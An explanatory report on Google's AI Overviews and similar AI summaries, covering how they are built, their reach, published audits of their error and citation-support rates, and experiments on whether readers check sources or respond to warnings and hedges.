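# How AI systems should behave when their errors reach millions of people before correction

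## Why does it matter that one system answers millions of people?

An AI Overview is a short answer that Google places above the links on its search results page. A language model, a program that has learned to write from vast amounts of text, composes the answer from web pages that Google's systems find. Google launched the feature in 2024, and by May 2026 it reached more than 2.5 billion people a month, according to *I/O 2026* by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026). These people came to search the web, and many did not ask for an AI's answer and may never check it.

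Other products show people AI-written text in much the same way, including phone notification summaries and the assistants built into phones and school software. When such a system makes a mistake, everyone who asks the same question can get the same wrong answer until someone finds and removes it. So its makers have to decide when it should withhold an answer, which sources it should trust, how to release changes, and what to do after an error reaches users.

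### How an AI Overview comes about

Google first decides whether to show an AI summary at all. According to its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a summary should appear only where it adds something to the ordinary results and where Google has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google tries to keep summaries away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and it may leave them off breaking news. It also tries to limit them in data voids, which are queries, often odd or nonsensical, with so little reliable material that jokes or planted pages rank first.

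Google does not publish the thresholds behind these rules, so outsiders have to infer them by running searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for 13.7% of them overall, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. The overall figure may not apply to ordinary searches, which can differ from trending ones. The gap between questions and other queries is more telling because, as Xu and colleagues note, less experienced searchers tend to type whole questions and so may see far more machine-written answers than people who type two keywords.

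The next step is retrieval, in which Google's ranking systems look for relevant, reliable pages in its index. The Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things, also supplies material. Of the web domains that the summaries cited, 29.8% appeared nowhere in the first page of results for the same query, so the reader often does not see a summary's sources in the list below it.

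A version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, then writes the text. Google's case for the reliability of AI Overviews relies heavily on grounding, which means basing an answer on retrieved pages that the reader can open. A model that summarises pages should invent less than one that answers from memory. It can still make mistakes, because the page may be false or, as Google concedes, the model may misread an accurate one. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims they checked.

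Google's summary links to its sources, so a reader can in principle trace each claim. Google puts the summary above every other result, and in some layouts above its own advertisements. It also cuts long summaries short until the reader clicks "Show more", so a reader can easily miss a qualification near the end.

Abstention means declining to answer, or showing no summary, because the answer may be wrong. When Google abstains in search, readers usually see only the ordinary list of links and can't tell that it withheld a summary, though occasionally a notice appears that no AI Overview is available. Outsiders also can't assume that a missing summary is a sign of caution, because Google leaves summaries out where it thinks they would add nothing.

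### What changes when the answer replaces the list

With a list of links, readers judge the sources themselves. Google still decides which pages come first, and a false page at the top misleads people too. But readers see several sources side by side, each under its own name, and have to pick one before learning much. They can often tell from the headlines alone that the sources disagree. A summary resolves or hides that disagreement before readers can see it.

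Chatbots also give a single answer in prose. But people open a chatbot on purpose, knowing what it is, whereas an AI Overview appears when they search as they usually do. Xu and colleagues suspect that many readers do not realise a machine wrote it. The two products have since become less distinct. AI Mode, a conversational form of Google's search, began in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment. By July 2026, Google had combined it with AI Overviews in one search experience, as Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

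Users cannot switch off Google's AI summaries. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* classes them as a core feature of Search. It offers a "Web" filter that reduces the results to plain links, but users must select it after each search. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) describes two workarounds. Adding "-ai" to a query removes the summary, unless the query is about AI. Chrome users can also make the Web filter their default by pasting a template into the browser's search settings, but when Corbett did this, the news stories, fact cards and search bar calculator disappeared along with the AI. The opt-out that Google was rolling out in the summer of 2026, discussed in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026), is available to websites but not to people searching.

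Even large institutions have had trouble avoiding AI in search. In September 2026 the school districts of New York and Los Angeles, the two largest in the United States, announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI. A Google vice president then told The New York Times that search and AI were "deeply integrated" and that students in schools that banned AI would lose access to search. Los Angeles disabled AI Overviews on its school devices in November anyway, probably with a third-party tool, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026). Few individuals will go to the trouble that this district of half a million students did.

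### How many people

Reach is the number of people who see one system's output. Google's count of AI Overviews users rose from more than a billion in March 2025 to over 2 billion a month that July, across more than 200 countries and territories and 40 languages (Google's *Q2 earnings call*). The latest official figure, from May 2026, is 2.5 billion. Since nobody has to turn the feature on, a "user" here is probably just someone whose searches brought up a summary.

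The number of searches is less certain. Google announced in March 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion a year, its first new total since the "at least 2 trillion" of 2016, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025). The search analyst Rand Fishkin published an independent estimate of 5.9 trillion the same day. Google still used the 5 trillion figure in its review of 2025's searches. The true number must be higher by now, because Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Pichai said in October 2026 that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

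Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. If 13.7% of them produced a summary, which is only a guess for searches in general, Google would show about 78 million summaries an hour. If one in a hundred contained a mistake, readers would see about 780,000 faulty summaries an hour.

AI Mode and the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, each passed a billion monthly users in 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier in the app's case (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). People usually open the app by choice, but in August 2026 Google said that it had turned Gemini on for many schoolchildren who used its Classroom software. In November it promised to make "off" the default. Unlike search answers, notification summaries appear without the reader asking a question. The phone condenses a batch of alerts into a line or two, which may be all its owner reads of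 a news story or a message.

### One mistake, many readers

Doctors, newspapers and neighbours have always given people wrong answers, and a single AI system may well be more accurate than most of them. But its mistakes are distributed differently, because it can repeat the same one to millions of people before it is corrected.

Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question, each of a different adviser who has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 500 people will be misinformed, and the number will rarely be far from that (the standard deviation is about 22). If all 10,000 instead ask one system that also has a 5% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, the expected number misinformed is still 500. But there is a 95% chance that nobody is misinformed and a 5% chance that everybody is. A single mistake repeated to everyone who asks the same question is called a shared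 error.

Someone who doubts an adviser can ask a second one, who will probably disagree with a wrong answer if the two are independent. Asking a second adviser doesn't help if both got the answer from the same system. But a shared error is much easier to repair, because one correction reaches every later reader, whereas nobody can correct 500 separate advisers one by one.

Real products fall between the two cases. A language model can word its answer differently each time, and small changes in a question can alter the reply. Google gives the example that, in AI Mode, "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different responses. But the same model given the same pages will often make the same mistake.

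### Counting exposures

An exposure is one showing of a wrong answer to one person. The time to correction runs from the first showing of the wrong answer until people stop seeing it. A simple product then gives the size of an error:

exposures = views per hour × share of those views that are wrong × hours until correction

If a model answers a question for 5,000 people every hour and is wrong every time, it produces 5,000 × 72 = 360,000 exposures to the error in 72 hours. Correcting the error after 36 hours would prevent 180,000 of them. If the model gave the wrong answer only a quarter of the time, the same 72 hours would produce 90,000 exposures.

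The example assumes steady traffic, but interest in a question is rarely steady, and a fast response helps most while interest is still rising. If the total stays at 360,000 views over 72 hours but hourly views halve every 12 hours, as they might after a news event, eight ninths of the exposures occur in the first 36 hours. A correction at that point prevents only 40,000 exposures. If hourly views double every 12 hours instead, the same correction prevents 320,000.

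The count also treats all exposures alike. A wrong film date and a wrong drug dose each count as one exposure, whether or not the reader believes them. Because the count measures only how far a mistake spreads, estimating the total harm means multiplying it by the average harm per exposure.

The formula gives three ways to reduce the total, each with its own drawbacks: showing fewer wrong answers, showing them to fewer people, and stopping them sooner. Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the total, and halving all three would reduce it from 360,000 to 45,000.

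Showing fewer wrong answers requires either a more accurate model or more abstention. Abstention works only if the system can tell its doubtful answers from its good ones, so its confidence must be informative. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Abstaining also withholds some correct answers from readers, and a larger audience doesn't clearly call for more caution, since more people receive the good answers as well as the bad.

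An operator can limit the audience by releasing each change to a small share of users first. A fault that reaches 1% of the 5,000 hourly readers causes 3,600 exposures in 72 hours instead of 360,000. However, the fault may last longer because fewer people are there to notice it. A gradual release also does not protect readers when the fault is in a newly planted web page.

Stopping an error sooner depends on someone finding it. Google gives readers a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting problems, which suit a mistake that thousands of people see in an afternoon but are less likely to catch errors on obscure questions. A wrong answer that 50 people see each hour might draw no complaints for 300 days, and by then it too will have been seen 360,000 times.

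## How often are AI search summaries wrong?

Published fault rates for AI Overviews range from under 10% to more than half, largely because researchers have counted different things. A summary is wrong if it states something false. A claim in it is unsupported if the cited pages do not back it, even if the claim is true. A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, for instance by leaving out a warning the reader needed.

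### Wrong answers

The best-known test was run for The New York Times by Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers compiled by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It ran the questions through Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the test covered 4,326 searches, and the summaries were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. The remaining 9% is the share of answers given that were wrong, excluding abstentions.

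Some of the mistakes came from misreading a good page. When asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. In another case, it linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. The second complaint is fair because OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed in screening, which probably makes them harder than most searches.

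Webb (2026) responds to the first complaint on the company's behalf in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, saying that Gemini models' scores on Google's own fact-checked version of the test are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. This is only partly reassuring because three points is a third of a 9% error rate.

Webb's account also shows that the 91% is based on 1,609 summaries, from well under half of the searches. Oumi kept only summaries whose citations all pointed to a specific passage that its software could find on the cited page. When a search produced no summary, the software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. The sample may therefore include summaries that someone searching once would not have seen.

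Oumi's accuracy score also counts a summary as correct if it answers the question asked, even if other details are false. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions a summary that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a former baseball pitcher, but the wrong date of death.

The improvement between the rounds is less certain than it appears from the two headline figures. Oumi could directly compare only 158 questions across both rounds. The share of wrong answers to those questions fell from 11% to 6%, a difference of about eight answers, which could be due to chance.

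Unlike a trivia question, which has one right answer, a medical question usually needs a longer reply that can contain several errors. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google over three days in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations for which physicians wrote marking criteria. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the answers. In a separate check, its marks agreed with physicians' marks slightly more closely than the physicians' marks agreed with one another.

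On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the summaries had none. But for 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had also named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions made such a claim. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Markers evidently find more errors when they look for a particular mistake than when they check whether anything is false.

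The 22.2% applies only to questions where physicians foresaw a particular trap, so it is not an error rate for health searches in general. HealthBench questions are also longer than most searches, averaging 44 words, because OpenAI wrote them for chatbots. But when Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis on single questions of 44 words or fewer, their main conclusions held.

### Claims that the cited pages don't back

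Xu and colleagues did not check whether summaries were true. They asked whether each claim matched the pages that Google cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the summaries into single factual claims, about 13 per summary. It then compared each claim with the full text of every page that the summary cited. The unsupported 11.0% of the 98,020 claims fell into three groups:

- No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims. One summary told readers that they could buy tickets for the Coachella festival on AXS, a ticket site that none of its sources named.
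- A cited page contradicted 2.7%. A summary had the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon, when the sources described it looping around the Moon without entering orbit.
- The cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%, such as whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024.

Two people then checked 100 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98. The other two were too lenient. The model did worse at splitting the text into claims, where it missed about one fact in six.

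The 11.0% figure is probably too high. The software didn't read pages on social media and video sites, which often block automated visitors, so it could not confirm any claim that relied on them. About 60% of the claims it marked as unmentioned or contradicted came from summaries that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

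Weather searches caused the other problem. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live data, and by the time the software fetched the cited pages, often hours or days later, the numbers had changed. In the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, fewer than half of the claims passed. Xu and colleagues treat 5.3% as a floor, but it still includes these mismatches. The true minimum is only a little lower, since the climate category supplied just 128 of the 7,583 summaries.

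Other audits have found far more unsupported text. Oumi's checking model classified only 67% of claims as supported, and Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the health statements that had a citation. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements in the summaries they studied. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped its head, and the summary included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

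Much of this gap comes from how strictly each team checked. Oumi compared claims only with the passage that Google's link pointed to, so a claim would fail even if the same page supported it three paragraphs later. Agnoli and colleagues used an earlier version of Oumi's model, HallOumi, which was stricter than their human checkers. It passed only 47.1% of the statements, which they adjusted to 56.7% to account for its strictness. The adjusted figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%.

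The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues found that health was the best-supported category, with 94.8% of claims supported, but they had only 74 health summaries, all from trending searches. In the HealthBench audit, support was lower for questions on which the physicians had more criteria to mark. Summaries with no citations were also most common for high-risk questions, at 17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

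The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or whole summaries. In the study of trending searches, 89% of claims were supported, but only 41.9% of summaries had every claim supported, because a summary with 13 claims has 13 chances to include an unsupported one. Oumi's comparable figure was 39%, the share of summaries that were both correct and fully supported.

If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 22% of summaries with 13 claims would have none (0.89^13). The actual share was nearly twice that, so unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same summaries. In 205 summaries (2.7%), fewer than half of the claims had support. If a system could recognise bad summaries, it could remove a disproportionate share of the unsupported claims by withholding a small number of summaries.

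News coverage of the Oumi test reported that, as accuracy improved, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Webb's breakdown shows that these percentages come from the 158 directly comparable questions and are shares of all the summaries, including wrong ones. As a share of correct answers, the figure rose from about 42% to 60%. A change that large is unlikely to be chance even in a small sample, though its exact size is uncertain. In the larger February sample, the figure was 57%.

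### Better sources and better answers

Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews draw on worse sources than ordinary results do. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran about 11,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. It rated the sources with Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that grades news outlets and other sites, and found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones. But the database covered only about a fifth of the domains, and the study combined the database's medium and low grades as "low".

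Xu and colleagues found the opposite in the spring of 2026. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sources cited in the summaries averaged 0.73 and the links on the first page of results averaged 0.61. Their scale covered more of the sites, about 60% of the summaries' citations and 49% of the first-page links. The choice of scale probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the summaries' sources still scored higher when they switched to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual accuracy.

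The difference in queries is a more likely explanation. Aral and colleagues took nearly nine in ten of their queries from three standard research collections of questions. About half of the trending searches were about sport. Across the trending searches, social media and video sites made up half of the first page of results, compared with 14% of the citations in the summaries. Those links lower the average for ordinary results even if few readers scroll far enough to see them.

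The advantage disappeared when Xu and colleagues looked only at the top of the page. The first link averaged 0.78, against 0.74 for the summary's sources on the same queries. The top three links were also slightly better, and the top five were almost level. In health, the HealthBench audit found that the top five results scored higher than the summary's sources on four of six credibility criteria, though the differences were small. So for a reader who would have clicked one of the first few links, the summary's sources are about as good or a little worse.

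Better sources may not improve the answers much. Xu and colleagues found that source quality and the share of supported claims were "largely independent", so a reputable source was little guarantee that the summary represented it faithfully.

How well a summary's citations support it is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In the HealthBench audit, the correlation between citation support and scores on the physicians' criteria was 0.01, and summaries that cited nothing scored about as well as those with citations. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer partly from what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, but their data can't show which. Either possibility would weaken Google's argument that grounding makes the summaries reliable.

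### Accurate but misleading

Counting false statements misses answers that leave out something important. In the HealthBench audit, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the summaries lost, and stated errors for 11%. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but 21.6% for completeness, which covers the key steps, caveats and danger signs that a physician would mention. Some of the shortfall is due to length, because the physicians wrote their criteria for longer chatbot answers. The summaries did much better on emergencies, directing people to care with the right urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases and failing to do so in about 21.

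*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) checked for medical safeguards in answers to 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. Only 11% of the AI Overviews contained one. The other 89% is not an error rate, because a missing safeguard is not a false statement and matters more for some questions than others. Google's older featured snippets, which are passages taken from a single web page and displayed above the links, contained safeguards in only 7% of cases.

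The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries grade more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The journalists checked whether the answers were accurate, credited reports to the right outlet, and distinguished opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

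The 45% figure therefore combines all three kinds of fault. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to the EBU's press release (2025). The study tested Gemini as an assistant, so the result doesn't directly apply to AI Overviews. The graders also worked for news organisations that compete with AI companies for an audience, and deciding whether an issue is "significant" takes judgement.

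The EBU and BBC found that the assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The study does not seem to have been repeated in 2026, as the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures that July (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026), a more recent round-up of three other audits, describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context, and so lend credibility to conspiracy theories.

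### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

The New York Times concluded from the Oumi test that Google gives "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour", as quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* Google handles about 571 million searches an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced a summary, but many don't.

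Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. That is what a 9% error rate would produce if half of all searches had a summary. The result depends heavily on coverage, the share of questions that the system answers:

| Share of searches with a summary | Basis | Summaries an hour | Wrong, at 9% |
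|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Every search counts | 571 million | 51 million |
| 67% | Aral and colleagues, US queries, 2025 | 382 million | 34 million |
| 50% | Share implied by Chandler's total | 285 million | 26 million |
| 16.0% | Xu and colleagues, each distinct query weighted equally | 91 million | 8 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, all trending queries | 78 million | 7 million |

The two measured shares, 67% and 13.7%, differ so much mainly because they come from different kinds of queries. Questions are far more likely than other searches to bring up a summary, and they made up two thirds of the queries that Aral and colleagues used but fewer than 8% of the trending searches. Summaries also appeared more often for some topics than others, from 7.5% of trending searches about politics to 26.6% of those about health and 46.1% of those about hobbies and leisure. Ordinary traffic has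 its own mix of questions, keywords and topics, which only Google knows.

Even with the right coverage, multiplying it by the 9% error rate would give only an estimate. The 9% comes from unusually hard trivia questions, so the rate for everyday searches could be lower. It also counts only errors in the main answer, so the rate of summaries with any false detail could be higher. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that Google's summaries are as accurate on the searches where they normally appear as they were on SimpleQA.

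Neither study of coverage weighted its queries by how many people typed them, so a wrong answer that a million people see counts the same as one that ten people see. When a system gives many people the same wrong answer, weighting could change the hourly total of errors a great deal, and the total would jump whenever the system got a popular question wrong.

A single search also doesn't show how long an error lasts. Xu and colleagues compared summaries for the same trending query on different days and found identical wording in only 0.06% of pairs and identical sources in 0.24%. A reworded summary can repeat an old mistake, but an error may also disappear and return without anyone at Google correcting it.

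A proper measurement would start with a random sample of the summaries Google showed, weighted by how often people saw each one, and human experts would check the claims. Only Google has the records to draw such a sample. Aral and colleagues want search companies to publish quarterly error rates from their internal tests, by topic. Until they do, 7 million and 51 million are best read as illustrations of what a 9% error rate could mean.

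### Would readers do better with links alone?

An error rate doesn't show whether a summary leaves people worse informed, because web pages also contain mistakes and people misread them. The Decoder points out that Oumi never tested what users would have learned from ordinary results. A summary that is right 91% of the time would be an improvement if people using only links found the right answer to 80% of the SimpleQA questions, but it would make them less accurate if they found it 95% of the time. Nobody has published how often people using only links answer these questions correctly.

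Ordinary search engines challenged false claims less often than AI chatbots did in one test, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. For the test, in August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. A list of links cannot correct a false premise, so the reader has to find a page that does. But AI Overviews usually offer a shorter exchange than chatbots do, so they may not share the chatbots' full advantage.

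Direct comparisons of people using AI and traditional search give more mixed results. Aral and colleagues describe two randomised experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people spent on a task. Users were about as accurate as those with traditional search when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

If that pattern holds for AI Overviews, summaries mostly save readers time but make them less accurate on the questions the summaries get wrong. Suppose summaries are wrong on 9% of questions, readers always believe them, and half of the misled readers would otherwise have found the right answer. Compared with links alone, the summaries would then turn 4.5% of all answers from right to wrong. Many of these errors would be concentrated on particular questions and shared by the readers who asked them.

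## Do readers notice the errors, and do warnings help?

Checking an AI summary against its linked sources takes effort, and readers first have to suspect an error, which is hard when they searched because they didn't know the answer. If most readers did check, a wrong summary would do little harm however many people saw it.

### How often people open a source

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults who let software record it. In March 2025, about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary,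 compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% figure may be too low because Chapekis and colleagues probably missed some clicks. They identified the cited sources by repeating the searches on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after people had made them, and Google's choice of sources changes from day to day. They also recorded no more than three sources per summary.

The other differences could partly reflect the kinds of searches that produce summaries, since a simple question may need no click anyway. They remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the query's length and form and for each person's habits, but browsing records alone can't show that the summaries caused them.

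An experiment gives stronger evidence. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) built a Chrome extension that could remove AI Overviews from the results page and move the other results up to fill the gap. In January 2026, 1,065 people in the United States joined the study, which followed each person for two weeks. The extension hid the summaries from 374 people chosen at random, left Google unchanged for 396, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode. So many people in the last group dropped out or found ways around AI Mode that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory.

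On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked through to other websites 38% less than people who couldn't (0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61). The share of searches with no such click was a third higher, at 72% compared with 54%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, so the summaries very likely caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later revised the drop in clicks to 39.8% and the rise in searches without one to 34.5%.

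Nearly all of the effect of hiding summaries on clicks came from those at the very top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Hiding a summary lower down made no difference to clicks. Google doesn't choose the position at random, so the searches that produced top and lower summaries may also have differed.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, because some people open a page to read more, and others compare a summary with the headlines below it without opening anything. Still, in the earlier example of 360,000 exposures, a 72% no-click rate would mean that about 259,000 ended without a visit to an outside page from that search. Neither team recorded whether the summaries were correct, and people may click more often when an answer looks wrong.

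More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure. Those who lost the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. Readers' own reports suggest that withholding a summary does them little harm, although the survey did not test whether they found the right answer.

The experiment also gives a better estimate of how common summaries are, because the participants were doing their own searches. About 42% of those searches triggered a summary. At the 9% error rate from the Oumi test, that would mean about 22 million wrong answers an hour. But the participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer and took paid surveys, so they may not search as everyone else does.

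### What a summary does to belief

Readers who don't open the sources may still be skeptical of a summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this by showing each of 2,004 US adults a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page for each topic always had the same 12 results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

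Four fifths of the participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written it from those 12 results, under instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore added no information to the results, and the opposing arguments were on the same page.

The summaries still changed people's attitudes. On a 6-point scale, people who saw a summary of the benefits were 0.38 points more favourable than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would make the average person who saw a summary of the benefits more favourable than roughly 60% of those who saw no summary.

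Intentions and policy views also moved overall in the direction the summaries favoured, but less consistently. Summaries of harms shifted both by about a third of a point, while the effects of summaries of benefits were too small to distinguish from chance. Moving a summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes by about a quarter of a point. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, who are also the least able to notice what a summary leaves out.

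The links on the mock page didn't work, so nobody could check a source, though this matters less because people seldom click links in real life. A bigger limitation is that Xu, Dash and colleagues asked for opinions right after showing the page, and half the participants finished the whole study in under five minutes. The shifts in opinion may have faded by the next day.

Links may make matters worse if people trust them without opening them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They kept the text the same but varied what appeared around it. Participants rated how far they trusted each answer and whether they would share it with a friend, both on 7-point scales:

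| What readers saw | Compared with | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | The plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad link among the sources | All links valid | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Colours marking confidence | The plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only doubtful passages coloured | Doubtful and well-supported passages coloured | −0.34 | −0.49 |
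| "5–35% of users found this helpful" | "65–95% of users found this helpful" | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | The plain AI answer | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Links raised readers' trust slightly, and by about as much when one of them was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Readers could discover the fault only by opening that link. They spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but even there a bad link had no detectable effect on trust. In the HealthBench audit, better-cited summaries were no more accurate, so the extra trust from links may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

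Other users' ratings had a larger effect than links, although Li and Aral had picked the rating percentages at random. Real ratings could be informative, but only if enough raters have noticed the errors.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment on checking a chatbot's answers, in which trust made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Lowering everyone's trust would therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others. Readers would gain more from a warning that helps them trust the right answers and doubt the wrong ones.

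### A warning on every answer

The simplest warning is a fixed disclaimer under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) calls such warnings "ubiquitous" on the major AI platforms. These disclaimers can't help a reader tell good answers from bad, because they are the same for both.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 90 of them wrong, and puts a warning on every answer. A reader with time to check 100 answers has to pick them at random and will catch about nine mistakes. If the system instead puts the warning on only 100 answers, 45 of which are wrong, checking those 100 catches 45 mistakes and leaves an error rate of 5% among the other 900.

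Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general relationship:

odds that an answer is wrong, given a warning = odds before the warning × (share of wrong answers with a warning ÷ share of right answers with a warning)

If every answer carries a warning, the warning appears on 100% of both wrong and right answers, so seeing it doesn't change the odds that an answer is wrong. In the selective example, the warning appears on 50% of the wrong answers and about 6% of the right ones, so seeing it multiplies those odds by about eight.

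A disclaimer could still do some good by making people more careful in general. If readers assume that 99% of answers are right when the true figure is 91%, they ought to be more doubtful. But a disclaimer has an effect only if people take it seriously, and then it also makes them doubt the 91% of answers that are correct.

The explanation that Li and Aral tested had no overall effect on trust. But it was a weak test of a warning, because it described Google's safeguards as well as the system's limits.

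The best evidence for disclaimers comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which compared several ways of getting people to rely on a language model only when it is right. On questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, only a standing disclaimer clearly worked. With it, people followed the model's bad advice less often and its good advice more often. Highlighting uncertain passages tended to make people rely on the model less, whether it was right or wrong.

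This is consistent with the argument from Bayes' rule, because an LSAT question usually contains everything needed to work out the answer. A reminder that the model can be wrong may prompt people to reason through the question themselves and so tell good advice from bad. Someone who has searched for a drug dose can't work out the answer that way. On the study's second task, none of the methods, including the disclaimer, reliably improved how people used the model's advice.

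### A hedge on the doubtful answer

A hedge is a phrase such as "I am not sure" attached to a particular answer or claim. It can help only if the system can tell to some degree when it is likely to be wrong, and language models often can. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared three models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They measured the models' confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Readers saw only the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

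Steyvers and colleagues measured how well models and readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. They took every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often the right one had received the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 75% and 78%, and the readers between 59% and 60%. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

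The models' normal writing evidently left out most of the useful information in their internal probabilities. People also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, even though the long ones didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a worry for AI Overviews, which average about 13 claims each.

In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and their confidence in the answers closely followed the wording. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. There, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment did not test a system that matched its hedges to its confidence, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain.

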